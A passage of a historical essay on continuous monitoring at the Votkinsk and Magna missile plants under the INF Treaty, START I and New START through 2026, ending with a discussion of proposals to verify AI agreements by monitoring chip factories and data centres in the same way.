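Podvig and Woolf (2019), in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*, studied both the radar and Cargoscan disputes and concluded that politics usually matters more than technical detail. They argue that technical solutions can make room for a political settlement, but that this works best when both governments want to avoid a quarrel. The radar is good evidence for their view, since the facts about it hardly changed between 1983 and 1989 while relations between the two countries changed enormously. Cargoscan is harder to use as evidence either way, because in March 1990 the problem was small and both governments wanted to resolve it.

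The two countries were trying to finish START I, which would cover the SS-25 and other long-range missiles. On 9 March, the day the railcars left Votkinsk, Baker had a meeting about START on his calendar, according to the document list in the US State Department's *Chapter 4, February–April 1990*. Negotiators for both countries expected the new treaty to include monitoring like that at Votkinsk and Magna, so they were watching the inspectors there closely. If the Soviet government had still been blocking the X-ray machine, it would have had trouble persuading the US Senate to trust it with another agreement.

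The United States could have retaliated at Magna, where the Soviet inspectors depended on American escorts for almost everything. The official history records no retaliation and describes monitoring at both plants as otherwise running much as the negotiators intended. Baker and Shevardnadze met in Washington on 4 April, days after the Americans at Votkinsk began scanning.

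## Monitoring under two treaties, 1991–2001

START I, completed in 1991, kept the monitoring of missile plant gates but changed the inspectors' job. Under the INF Treaty, Americans at Votkinsk had to establish that no SS-20 was leaving. START I limited long-range missiles without banning them, so the inspectors also had to count the SS-25s that came out. The new treaty gave them no right to X-ray a missile in its canister or to open the canister.

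Presidents Bush and Gorbachev signed START I on 31 July 1991. Three weeks later, hard-line Communists tried to overthrow Gorbachev, and by the end of the year the Soviet Union had broken up. Willford (1997), in *A Brief History of the On-Site Inspection Agency*, records that INF monitoring continued without interruption. START I could not take effect right away because four of the new states had Soviet nuclear weapons on their territory. Ukraine removed the last obstacle in November 1994 by joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a state without nuclear weapons.

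START I took effect on 5 December 1994, and American monitoring under it began at Votkinsk on 12 January 1995. The team already living there took on the new duties, and for the next six years it checked the same railcars under both START I and the INF Treaty.

### Why count missiles at the factory

Satellites can photograph a fixed missile silo, but an SS-25 travelled on a truck and could be almost anywhere within a large area. Even an inspector at its base might not see it. The *Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities*, as published by the Federation of American Scientists, usually gave the host up to 24 hours to bring its launchers back for an inspection, except for any kept away by circumstances beyond its control. After an exercise in which launchers had scattered from several bases, inspectors could visit no more than 40 percent of those bases.

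Counting launchers would also have missed spare missiles in storage, which START I limited too. But every missile from Votkinsk, whether for a launcher or for storage, had to pass through one gate. If inspectors counted them there, the United States could keep a running total:

missiles that should exist = missiles declared at the start + missiles that left the plant − missiles launched or destroyed.

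Suppose Russia declared 300 missiles, 40 more left the plant, and Russia launched or destroyed 35. It should then have had 305. An inspector could not have determined from the total whether a particular missile in a garage was one of the 305, so the negotiators also gave each missile a serial number, which they called a "unique identifier".

The Federation of American Scientists' *Procedures for the Inspection of Covered Objects, Containers, Launch Canisters, Vehicles* describes how this worked. The missile's owner put the number on the canister, using its own technology. If the missile left the factory after July 1991, the owner also numbered the first stage and told the other side which canister it went with. The plant gave the inspectors each new missile's number before the missile reached the portal, and they could read the number on the canister as it left. Later notices of changes in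 the missile force included the missile's location and number, according to the U.S. State Department's *Notification Protocol*. If an inspector at a base found a number not on the list, the United States would have had good evidence of an undeclared missile.

A country could have tried to cheat by putting one number on two missiles. Since it applied the numbers itself, the copy would have looked genuine. But the Americans at Votkinsk would have noticed the same number leaving the plant twice, so the country would have had to build the extra missile at an unmonitored plant and keep it away from any base where inspectors might find it in the wrong place.

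A secret factory therefore remained the main weakness in monitoring, as it had been under the INF Treaty. START I did revive suspect-site inspections, which the United States had given up in 1987. These covered sites such as missile plants where monitoring had ended, but inspectors could not demand entry to whatever building they chose.

### How inspectors confirmed a missile

The plant had to announce any cargo large enough to hold a mobile missile at least 30 minutes before it reached the portal. If the cargo contained missiles, the plant gave their number and type in writing. Before a missile could leave, the inspectors looked into the railcar, measured the canister at places their escorts chose and read the serial number. A measurement within 3 percent of the declared figure was acceptable, which allowed an error of more than half a metre on a 19-metre canister.

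This was enough for a count, though it looks lax after the quarrel over Cargoscan. Every missile the plant declared counted toward the total, whatever the canister held, and Russia had no obvious reason to declare a missile that did not exist. The inspectors had more reason to worry about a missile in cargo that supposedly contained none.

Under START I, the stricter checks therefore applied to canisters that the plant declared empty. The plant had to prove that these held no missile, and it could choose to open an end, take out the contents or let the inspectors make an image. If it wanted an image and the site had no imaging machine, it had to give six months' notice. Under the INF Treaty, by contrast, the Americans had fought for the right to X-ray loaded canisters.

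Inspectors at the gate could not tell whether a missile carried more warheads than Russia had declared. Other START I inspectors checked this at missile bases, where they could choose a missile and look at its front section.

The START I size limits also suited that treaty's missile count better than they suited the INF ban. The two sides eventually agreed on a length of 17.46 metres for Russian missiles, and START I inspectors could search a vehicle only if its cargo space was at least 97 percent as long, or about 16.9 metres. The INF limit for railcars at Votkinsk was 14 metres. A complete SS-20 measured 16.49 metres outside its canister, so it could in principle have left in a vehicle too short for START I inspectors to search. This made no difference before June 2001, because inspectors at the same gate could still use their INF rights.

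### The two sets of rules compared

| | INF Treaty | START I |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Show that no banned missile leaves | Count permitted mobile missiles and show that no others leave |
| Plants | A plant assembling a missile with a look-alike stage, and a former production site in the other country | Listed plants that made long-range missiles for mobile launchers |
| Size of team | 30 | 30, with extra people for installation, maintenance and handovers |
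| Exits | One portal and two smaller exits | One portal, two road exits and up to four narrow doors for staff |
| Aircraft inside the fence | Only in an emergency | In an emergency, or if the plant told the inspectors in advance |
| Loaded canister | Measure it, make an image, and open up to eight a year | Measure it and read its serial number |
| End of monitoring | After 13 years, or sooner if assembly of the look-alike missile stopped for 12 months | Normally within a year of notice that production had stopped |

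Several changes in START I would have solved problems that the Americans had at Votkinsk in 1988 and 1989. The treaty let each side send 15 extra people to survey a site and install equipment, for up to 90 days in all. This brought the total to 45 people, the most that Jim Saunders of Hughes had suggested for the installation period.

As before, the inspecting party had to hand over its operating manuals and discuss them with the host. START I extended this requirement to installation drawings, which had been missing for Cargoscan. If an escort thought equipment could do something unrelated to monitoring, the host could still impound it, but the escort now had to explain why, and both sides had to record their views in a joint document. They could then take the dispute to the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission, START I's counterpart to the Special Verification Commission.

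Communications, which had been poor at Votkinsk, also improved. Under START I, the team could use a satellite link if it could not get a fax to its own country through the embassy within 20 minutes. It could also send home photographs and other monitoring data, as long as it did not encrypt them. The INF arrangement had not included sending data off site.

Votkinsk already had most of the standard American equipment. The Americans could also put cameras along the whole fence, no more than 50 metres apart, and use devices to check that the cameras' signals were genuine. The host supplied the scales for road vehicles. The standard equipment did not include an X-ray machine, although the two sides could agree to add equipment.

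New rules also covered the fence. The plant could not have an open tunnel under the monitored strip around it, and had to warn the inspectors before putting up a crane within 20 metres. An inspector watching only the gate could have missed a missile taken out through a tunnel or lifted over the fence, although a 40-tonne canister would have been hard to lift out unnoticed.

### Pavlograd and Promontory

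START I gave the United States the right to monitor a plant at Pavlograd in Ukraine, which had made the SS-24, a long-range, multiple-warhead missile that could travel by train. Russia had the same right at Promontory, Utah, where the Thiokol Corporation assembled the American Peacekeeper. The United States deployed the Peacekeeper only in silos but had planned to put some on trains, so the treaty treated it as a mobile missile. At these plants, inspectors could search vehicles or containers up to five times a year for first-stage motors with their nozzles attached. This right did not apply to Votkinsk's SS-25, which carried one warhead.

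Ukraine announced on 14 November 1992 that Pavlograd had stopped making SS-24s. When START I took effect two years later, the United States insisted on monitoring the plant anyway. Brigadier General Gregory Govan, the director of the On-Site Inspection Agency, arrived with a team of 26 on 12 January 1995. The agency had no existing post there, as it did at Votkinsk, so it had to fly in more than 140,000 pounds of equipment and supplies from Germany and truck them to the plant.

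Ukraine and the United States disagreed about how long the American team could stay. The protocol normally allowed monitoring for up to a year after a country gave notice that production had ended. But if production stopped before 31 May 1994, monitoring could continue until 31 May 1995. Ukraine said this exception meant the Americans had to leave by that date. The United States replied that the exception extended monitoring at plants where it had begun before May 1994, and did not shorten it anywhere else.

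Ukraine's reading fit the wording better. START I monitoring could not have begun anywhere before May 1994, because the treaty was not yet in force, so on the American reading the exception applied to no plant. But the Americans' complaint about the result was reasonable. In 1991 the negotiators had probably expected the treaty to take effect soon enough for the exception to guarantee a long period of monitoring, and the delay reduced that period to less than five months.

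The governments settled the matter in high-level talks, including a summit in Kiev. President Clinton agreed to end monitoring on 31 May 1995 in return for concessions, among them periodic suspect-site inspections to check that Pavlograd had not resumed production. Willford does not name the other concessions. The inspections were a smaller concession than they sound, because the protocol already provided for them at a plant where monitoring had ended, unless its owner had converted it to certain other uses, in which case inspectors could visit under different rules. The Americans packed up their new post and took everything home within about four weeks.

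Russia seems never to have set up a post at Promontory. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which absorbed the On-Site Inspection Agency in 1998, describes Promontory as the place where START I monitoring in the United States "was to be located". Russia's right to establish a post there ended on 27 April 2001, a year after the United States gave notice that Peacekeeper production had stopped. Cost may have kept Russia from setting one up, since its government was short of money for much of the 1990s and could count Peacekeepers in their silos by satellite.

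*Russian Inspection Station*, a web page about the Soviet buildings at Magna, reports that inspectors also used them for START I. This is probably a mistake, because the American plant that START I opened to Russian monitoring was Promontory, and the inspectors at Magna were there to look for Pershing motors.

### The end of INF monitoring

The 13 years of INF monitoring ended on 31 May 2001. The last regular change of inspectors at Magna was on 4 May. The Deseret News reported a few days later that officials from Moscow would take many of the inspectors' places for the final week. They planned to lower the Russian flag on 28 May, sign a last monthly report, attend a ceremony and a banquet in West Jordan the next day, and fly home on 30 May. They had asked for help finding charities to take what they left behind, and the Boy Scouts had already claimed some of it.

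Senator Orrin Hatch, who had warned of spies in 1988, now praised the inspectors' work. He wrote that it had shown that "the ultimate measure of any treaty is verification". The monitoring building and the two booths went to Wendover, on the Utah–Nevada border, with their Russian furniture and equipment still inside.

By the end of monitoring in 2001, each team had produced 155 monthly reports, but the treaty's secrecy rule covered the totals in them. The Americans could have opened at most 104 canisters at Votkinsk, eight in each of the 13 years. If traffic at Magna stayed near its 1988 level, roughly 300,000 vehicles left the Hercules plant while Soviet and then Russian inspectors watched, though most were too small to need a search.

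Neither government is known to have found a banned missile or stage at either gate. The American compliance reports support this, because they list no violation nearly as serious as an SS-20 leaving Votkinsk would have been.

The result is stronger evidence for the years after Cargoscan began operating than for the 20 months before. How much cheating the inspectors deterred is also impossible to tell. The Soviet Union may never have intended to build another SS-20, in which case the result would have been the same without inspectors. But the United States could not have known that in 1988, and without the inspections it would have had much less reason to believe it in 2001.

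Only the INF part of American monitoring at Votkinsk ended in 2001, though some accounts give that year as the end of all American monitoring there. Up to 30 Americans stayed under START I, which kept the post open until December 2009, and they continued to record the serial numbers of SS-25s and the newer SS-27s. Russia no longer had anyone stationed at an American plant. The INF Treaty still banned production of the SS-20, but the Americans no longer had the right to look inside a loaded canister to check.

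## The last years at Votkinsk and what replaced monitoring, 2001–2026

After June 2001, the Americans at Votkinsk still watched the portal day and night and patrolled the fence twice a day, but months could pass without a missile to inspect. A former inspector called the work "very monotonous" in a Global Security Newswire article by Elaine Grossman, reprinted in the Congressional Record (2009).

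Military officers served there for three or six weeks at a time. Employees of Raytheon, which had taken over the contract from Hughes, worked for nine weeks and then had three weeks off. A Facebook page for the post showed staff in swimsuits, sitting on beach chairs in several inches of snow. The former inspector compared the place to *M\*A\*S\*H*, the television comedy about an army medical unit in the Korean War.

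Inspectors at a plant that obeyed the treaty would have had little to report, so their boredom was a poor measure of the post's value. In *Senate Executive Report 111-6* of October 2010, the U.S. Senate Foreign Relations Committee called monitoring under the INF Treaty and START I "an immense success" and said that visits to Russian sites had shown that some earlier American estimates of Soviet weapons production were too high. Some of the experts in Grossman's article were less sure how much militarily useful information had come from Votkinsk itself.

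The Russian government objected that only its plant had foreign inspectors. It also complained about START I's restrictions on mobile missiles, which affected only Russia because the United States had no such missiles.

The treaty had given both countries similar rights, but Russia had never used its own at Promontory. Still, by 2009 Russia was putting up with foreign inspectors and getting nothing similar in return.

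### Letters about trucks

START I allowed the United States only two cargo flights a year to supply the post, so the Americans also needed road transport. Russia provided vehicles to carry cargo between Votkinsk and Frankfurt and Darmstadt in Germany, through Belarus. In March 2002 the governments exchanged letters on how this would work. The procedures used Format 144, the START I notice for additional messages.

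On 7 June 2005, representatives of Russia, the United States and Belarus exchanged four letters in Geneva agreeing that messages numbered 144A to 144E counted as Format 144. Russia wrote to the other two governments, and each wrote back to accept, according to an American diplomatic cable in Scoop's *JCIC-XXVII* (2005). George Look, who signed for the United States, was apparently the same official who had led the American experts in the Cargoscan talks of 1990.

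It is unclear from the letters who raised the question. Perhaps an official queried a notice because of the extra letter. The problem was tiny, but a disputed notice might have delayed a truck carrying the post's supplies at a border. Officials on the route could not safely decide that the wording did not matter, so three governments had to confirm it.

### Who gave up the post

START I was due to expire on 5 December 2009, although the parties could extend it by five years. Neither the United States nor Russia wanted to, according to *Strategic Arms Control After START*, a 2010 Congressional Research Service report. Both found the inspections expensive and complicated. Russia also wanted to deploy its new RS-24 mobile missile with three warheads. START I counted the RS-24 as a version of the single-warhead SS-27, so Russia could not lawfully deploy it with three warheads until the treaty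 expired.

President George W. Bush's administration wanted a much simpler arrangement. In 2002 the United States and Russia had signed the Moscow Treaty, which required each to reduce its deployed long-range warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 by the end of 2012. It did not limit missiles or include inspections. One official said the administration had "no appetite for those big, giant documents" that tried to regulate every part of the two arsenals.

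In October 2008 the administration proposed a short, binding treaty that would repeat the Moscow Treaty's limits, with an informal arrangement for occasional visits to some sites. The proposal left out monitoring at Votkinsk. This made sense for a treaty that limited only warheads, because counting missiles as they left a factory could not show whether Russia was complying. American intelligence officials reportedly disagreed with the wider approach, arguing that without START I's inspections and data they could not confidently judge whether Russia was complying with the Moscow Treaty.

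Russia rejected the proposal because it wanted a formal treaty that also limited missiles and bombers, though it did not want inspectors at its missile plant.

A year later, American officials were arguing about who had given up the post. The Washington Times (2009) reported on 1 December that President Obama's officials had told Congress they "got stuck" with a deal the Bush administration had made to close it. Paula DeSutter, who had been responsible for verification in Bush's State Department, denied this, saying she had sent Russia a proposal in November 2008 but the two governments had never agreed to it. She thought the Obama administration should have kept the post because it had decided to limit missiles as well as warheads. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association, an advocacy group, replied that the new administration could not have renegotiated the previous year's accord.

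DeSutter was right that there was no accord. The Congressional Research Service dates the proposal a month earlier than she did, but says that Russia turned it down and that talks in November and December 2008 ended without agreement. Obama's negotiators were therefore free to ask for plant monitoring.

The United States would have found it hard to keep the post, though. Russia had long wanted the Americans to leave and now knew that the previous administration had been willing to go. The United States would probably have had to give up something else in return.

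It is unclear how hard the Americans tried to keep monitoring. The Washington Times reported that the administration had decided not to seek an agreement that would let the inspectors stay. But three days later, *Russia opposes monitoring of missile plants under new deal with U.S* (2009), from the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti, reported that Washington was insisting on continued monitoring. Perhaps the Americans were still asking for plant monitoring in the new treaty but had stopped trying to keep the existing team in place.

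A source close to the talks told RIA Novosti that Russia refused because its inspectors had not monitored a similar American plant since 2001, and because both sides had many other arms control measures available. The agency added that the Russians had left Utah after the United States stopped making intercontinental missiles, but it confused Magna, the plant they had left, with Promontory.

### The last weeks

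On 20 October 2009, American and Russian representatives in Geneva signed an agreement on closing the post. *Start Follow-On Negotiations, Geneva* (2009), another American cable on Scoop, contains the text. By the day START I expired, the inspectors had to hand over a last monthly report, stop monitoring and leave Russia. The Americans also had to return five buildings in usable condition: the Roosevelt Building (the team's headquarters), the Washington, Jefferson and Lincoln Buildings (where the inspectors lived) and a warehouse.

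The team leader and the Russian escort had to list everything else and mark it for removal or transfer to Russia. Russian experts could examine whatever the Americans were taking home, with the inspectors present. Equipment under a "dual key" system, which presumably required both sides to unlock, had to go back to the United States unless the team leader and the escort agreed otherwise. Russia promised not to tax anything the Americans left behind.

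Another exchange of letters added Kaiserslautern to the two German cities that trucks carrying the Americans' equipment could use. The trucks had to be out of Belarus by the day the treaty expired.

In November, Senator Richard Lugar, the senior Republican on the Foreign Relations Committee, introduced a bill that would have required the White House to negotiate keeping some inspections, including those at Votkinsk, until a new treaty was ready. Lugar recalled that when the Senate considered the Moscow Treaty, the Bush administration had said there would be plenty of time to extend START I's monitoring or negotiate a replacement, but it had done neither.

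But the bill came too late to keep the Votkinsk post open, because the administration had already agreed to close it. Congressional officials said nobody had told them. The Washington Times (2009) reported on 5 December that the administration called legislation unnecessary because it was preparing a temporary agreement itself. The two governments failed to finish that agreement in time and promised only to keep working "in the spirit" of START I. Even if they had finished it, the Americans would still have left Votkinsk.

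The last American inspectors left the plant on Friday 4 December 2009, 21 years and five months after the first team began work there.

### The argument over the RS-24

Senator Jon Kyl, an Arizona Republican, had complained about the closure in the Senate on 21 November. He said the RS-24 would be the first road-mobile missile with several warheads that could strike separate targets, and published reports suggested it would make up 80 percent of Russia's land-based intercontinental missiles by 2016. He asked how the United States would monitor it without inspectors at Votkinsk. The commander of Russia's missile forces had said that assembly and deployment of the RS-24 would begin once START I expired, just after the Americans were due to leave.

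A Republican Senate aide told The Washington Times that Russia could now "deploy hundreds of missiles" that the United States would struggle to count. In an article Kyl put in the record, a Russian commentator wrote that Russia planned to add 30 new missiles a year. At that rate, 200 would have taken nearly seven years. But he also wrote that Russia might speed up. An inspector at the gate would have noticed the change quickly.

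Kimball accused Kyl of inconsistency, because Kyl had not criticised the Bush administration in 2008 for its plan to drop the same inspections. Kyl's aide answered that the senator had always cared about verification but was worried about Obama's plan to cut warheads well below Bush's target. This answer was only partly convincing, because the top of Obama's proposed range was 1,675 warheads, 25 fewer than the bottom of Bush's.

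Kyl was right that nobody would count the RS-24s at the gate. But he worried about the missile mainly because it carried several warheads, and the inspectors at Votkinsk had never been able to count warheads.

Some people doubted that the post was worth keeping. A retired nuclear weapons officer told Grossman that if the Russians wanted to hide something, they would "go and do it someplace else". He had a point, but building a second factory in secret would have been expensive and risky, and without inspectors at Votkinsk, Russia could have produced extra missiles there instead.

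### A notice in place of an inspector

Obama and President Dmitry Medvedev signed a new treaty, New START, on 8 April 2010. It took effect on 5 February 2011, so for 14 months after START I expired, neither country had inspectors at the other's sites or had to report new missiles. One senator said in December 2010 that American monitoring had "essentially gone black", according to the Congressional Record (2010). If Russia built 30 missiles a year as planned, it produced about 35 during that gap. The United States had to rely on Russia's declarations and its own intelligence to know how many there were when the new count began.

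New START limited each country to 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers and 1,550 deployed warheads. According to NTI's *New START Treaty*, the agreement had no continuous monitoring at factories. Instead, each country had to notify the other when a missile left the factory.

The form for solid-fuel missiles was called Format 9, and the U.S. Department of Defense publishes it with the treaty's other forms. The sender gave the type and number of missiles, each missile's serial number, the factory's name and coordinates, and the date the missiles would leave. As under START I, later notices reported where each missile went.

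The Senate committee's report says the factory notice had to arrive at least 48 hours before the missile left, while NTI says it had to arrive within 48 hours of the missile leaving. The committee is probably right, since it was explaining the treaty to senators about to vote on it. The difference matters because advance notice gave the United States time to point a satellite at the plant and the railway line outside.

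American inspectors could then check some of the numbers in person, since New START allowed each country 18 inspections a year. Ten of these could be at bases with deployed missiles, where inspectors could also choose a missile and count the warheads it actually carried. For a missile like the RS-24, this was an improvement on START I, which had only let inspectors check that a missile carried no more warheads than the number the treaty assigned to its type.

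The notices were much cheaper than keeping 30 people at Votkinsk, and they covered every plant that made solid-fuel long-range missiles. But they recorded only the missiles Russia chose to report.

If Russia had sent a notice for three missiles and then shipped four, an inspector at the gate would have stopped each railcar and seen the fourth missile. Without inspectors, the United States would have had only the three serial numbers in the notice and perhaps a satellite photograph of the train. The photograph might have shown an extra railcar, but it could not have shown whether that car held a missile or machinery. Clouds over the plant that day might have prevented any useful photograph.

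Inspectors at bases could have found the fourth missile, but Russia could have kept it somewhere the treaty did not let them visit. Russia could also have put one serial number on two missiles more easily than under START I, because no inspectors were at the plant gate to notice the repeated number.

Some members of the Senate committee doubted that serial numbers and extra notices would add much, and these measures could not replace an independent count at the factory. But the United States needed that count less than it had under START I, which limited spare mobile missiles as well as deployed ones. New START did not limit spare missiles, so Russia could lawfully build and store more as long as it reported them.

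Russia also had little reason to cheat on the limit for deployed weapons. The committee predicted in 2010 that Russia would struggle to afford as many missiles and bombers as the treaty allowed. In September 2014 Russia declared 528, so it could have openly deployed another 172 without exceeding the limit.

The main loss was early warning. If Russia had decided to build many more missiles than it reported, perhaps to deploy them quickly after leaving the treaty, inspectors at Votkinsk would have seen each one leave the plant. Without inspectors, the United States had to hope that satellites or other intelligence would reveal the increase. Robert Gates, then director of central intelligence, had already told the Senate in 1992 that it would be difficult to count mobile missiles that were not deployed.

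Admiral Michael Mullen, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought that New START would on balance improve American understanding of the Russian arsenal. That is plausible for warheads but harder to accept for missile production. In any case, the senators could no longer keep the inspectors at Votkinsk, and the committee noted that their only choice was between New START's checks and none.

### The end of the notices

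In 2020 the two countries stopped inspections because of the COVID-19 pandemic. They continued to exchange notices, so the United States still received the serial numbers of new missiles but could no longer check them at bases. In August 2022 Russia refused to let inspections resume. It said that American travel restrictions, imposed after the invasion of Ukraine, kept Russian inspectors from visiting the United States.

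Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START on 21 February 2023. Russia promised to stay within the treaty's limits and to keep announcing test launches of long-range missiles. The US State Department said in June that Russia was no longer sending the required notices about its nuclear forces, and the United States stopped sending its own. The factory notices had lasted about 12 years, a little over half as long as the inspectors were at Votkinsk.

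Russia promised to announce launches, but the United States could not tell from those announcements how many missiles Russia was making, because a country might test one missile in a year and build 30.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. Two days later, in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, an episode of their arms control podcast, Lewis and Stein (2026) discussed a reported informal understanding that neither the United States nor Russia would do anything drastic for six months while they talked about a new agreement. The talks seem to have produced nothing. On 5 August, six months after the treaty expired, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) that Russia had offered to keep the main limits and that Washington had refused to hold talks under current conditions.

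President Trump wanted a new agreement that would include China. China had little reason to accept, because it had just over 600 warheads while the United States and Russia each had more than 5,000, according to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). The three countries' presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported that they set no date for it and announced no arms control talks. In December, Kimball wrote in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that the United States was still not negotiating with either Russia or China.

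No treaty now requires Russia or the United States to admit inspectors to its missile plants or to report the missiles that leave them. Each can still watch the other's factories by satellite. New START banned interference with those satellites, but the treaty has expired.

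## Proposals to monitor AI chip factories and data centres in the same way, 2023–2026

Developers train the largest AI models on thousands of specialised processors called AI chips. The chips are expensive, a few companies make nearly all of them, and they run in data centres that use a lot of electricity. Since 2023, several writers on AI governance have suggested that governments could verify limits on AI by tracking these chips. Some cite the monitoring of missile plants as a precedent, but they draw different lessons from it, and most want inspectors to see much more than the INF Treaty allowed.

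### How the proposals use the precedent

In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) reviewed how governments had verified nuclear treaties, including by continuously monitoring missile plants. He found that the strongest systems, such as those of the INF Treaty and START I, had no known major failures. This record would not include violations that nobody noticed.

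Baker was mainly interested in verification mechanisms built into the chips, which inspectors would check were present and intact during visits. He did not suggest guarding the gates of data centres. He drew a political lesson from the missile treaties. Governments had let foreign inspectors work close to their secrets, and they had accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones, where more was at stake. He therefore advised starting with a limited system for AI that governments could expand later. Votkinsk fits this advice, since START I monitoring there began with a team and buildings already in place.

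*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) proposed permanent monitoring more directly. It suggested that inspectors could be present "at facilities at all times", at both data centres and chip factories, and cited START I as a precedent. START I's inspectors stayed outside the plant and checked what left it, but inspectors at AI facilities would look for violations such as tampering with hardware, which they could not see from the gate. The proposal therefore drops the limit on access that had protected the missile plants' secrets. The paper suggests giving inspectors just enough access to rule out forbidden training without showing them exactly what the chips are doing, which would be hard to arrange.

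*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) contains the proposal most similar to the monitoring at Votkinsk and Magna. It lists "perimeter and portal continuous monitoring" of data centres, cites START I's rules for it, and rates it as highly feasible in under two years. Everything entering or leaving would pass through portals that both sides monitor. Scher and Thiergart think existing fences and cameras would probably be good enough if the two sides could share them.

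That rating covers only preventing the removal of chips, not monitoring what they compute. Scher and Thiergart also leave network traffic out of the estimate, although they note that monitoring it could make it harder to smuggle out a model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training. They also rate continuous monitoring of chip factories as highly feasible within a year, but that monitoring would use inspectors, cameras and interviews with employees.

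*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a complete draft treaty. Superintelligence here means AI that is much smarter than people at every intellectual task. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs that used more than 10^24 calculations, slightly less than developers had used for some leading models of 2025. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 NVIDIA H100s, which are common AI chips, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility.

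Scher and colleagues cite INF monitoring as a precedent for monitoring chip production. They admit that chips are harder to monitor than missiles, because an inspector cannot tell from the outside what a chip does. They think watching a data centre's perimeter would provide only "some clues", from its electricity use, heat and network traffic. They would add tamper-proof cameras, inspectors inside the building and controls on the chips.

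The draft's summary of the INF rules wrongly states that inspectors could not go inside the trucks leaving a plant. The Americans at Votkinsk routinely climbed into railcars, so the precedent supports closer checks on cargo than the draft suggests, though it does not support going inside the plant.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight such plans. Seven include on-site inspectors to check how chips are being used, but only three include inspections of chip factories.

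No government appears to have proposed stationing inspectors at AI chip factories or data centres. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent suggested an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September 2026 and kept chip export controls out of the proposal, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). A November event notice, *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (Brookings, 2026), describes a formal dialogue between the two countries and an emergency channel for incidents. An alert system depends on a country reporting its own accidents, so it is closer to New START's factory notices than to the monitoring post at Votkinsk.

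Researchers outside government have gone further. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 24 November 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western authors, examined what the United States and China could and could not verify together.

### Why chip factories look promising

Only a few factories would need monitoring. Scher and colleagues report that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, the main processors in AI systems. They also report that probably only two or three plants can run the process used to make most AI chips. Three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the fast memory that the processors need. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

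Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, compared AI chip production with the nuclear industry. Each type of equipment that nuclear exporters have agreed to control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three.

This would help with the risk of a secret second plant, the worst weakness of monitoring at Votkinsk. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a secret factory for the most advanced AI chips infeasible today because it would have to be so large and complex. They expect that to remain true for some years. But if developers learn to train dangerous models on simpler chips, a secret factory could be simpler too.

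*The Closing Window* (2026) recommends restricting exports of chip-making equipment so that production stays in a few places. China is already building its own supply chain, so the number of plants that would need monitoring is likely to grow even with these restrictions.

Gate monitoring would also suit the factories' owners, because inspectors could count finished chips and record their serial numbers without learning manufacturing secrets. Counting chips this way is closer to START I, under which inspectors counted permitted missiles, than to the INF Treaty, under which they looked for a banned one. The draft agreement has similar paperwork, with 14 days' notice before anyone moves chips and a chip register that governments update at least every 90 days.

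But inspectors would have to count far more chips than missiles. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 20.2 million advanced AI chips in the world, whereas Votkinsk was expected to make perhaps 30 missiles a year. A plant that made five million chips a year would finish one about every six seconds, day and night, so machines would have to read the serial numbers. A loss of a thousand chips would be only 0.02 percent of that plant's annual output, and inspectors would notice it only if their count were more accurate than that.

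Inspectors would also need to check that the chips were what the factory claimed. For agreements that restrict research on better chips, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests taking some apart to check their performance. This resembles the Americans' right to open eight canisters a year at Votkinsk, but inspectors could sample many more chips. If 1 percent of a plant's chips were prohibited, testing 300 at random would give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one, since 0.99^300 is about 0.05. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 for an H100, destroying 300 chips would cost about $9 million, or 0.006 percent of the value of the plant's output in this example.

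These tests would catch forbidden chips mixed in with lawful ones. They would not catch chips that left without passing the inspectors.

### How many chips fit in a crate

The table shows how many AI chips could fit, at three points in the supply chain, in a crate just under the size that Hercules originally had to declare at Magna (3.68 metres long and 1.02 metres across). The crate's inside measurements are assumed to be 3.6 by 1 by 1 metres. The item sizes are also assumptions and allow for some packaging. The server is about as big as a standard one with eight H100s.

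| What is in the crate | Space for each item | AI chips in the crate | Time to reach the draft agreement's training limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers with eight chips each | 90 × 50 × 40 cm | 128 | 3 months |
| Separate cards with one chip each | 30 × 15 × 8 cm | 864 | 2 weeks |
| Finished chips in trays, not yet on cards | 10 × 10 × 2 cm | 18,000 | 16 hours |

The servers are counted as four along the length, two across and two high, which gives 16 servers and 128 chips. The last column is based on the estimate by Scher and colleagues that 16 H100s would take about two years to do 10^24 calculations. With *n* chips, the time is two years × 16/*n*. This assumes that the chips are already installed and connected and that a large group works as efficiently as a small one, which is optimistic for 18,000 chips. Newer chips would be faster.

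Even the crate of servers holds eight times as many chips as the draft agreement allows outside a monitored facility. The crate of trays holds enough chips for a data centre that satellites could probably detect once it was running, but the chips could be split among several buildings.

A lower size limit would not help much, because a single card fits in a backpack. Inspectors would have to check every vehicle and bag, or put everything through a scanner.

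A chip factory has good reason to guard against the theft of goods worth $31,000 each. Those precautions cannot be relied on to stop the company or the government from diverting chips, because the guards would be working for whoever was diverting them.

### Plants in other countries

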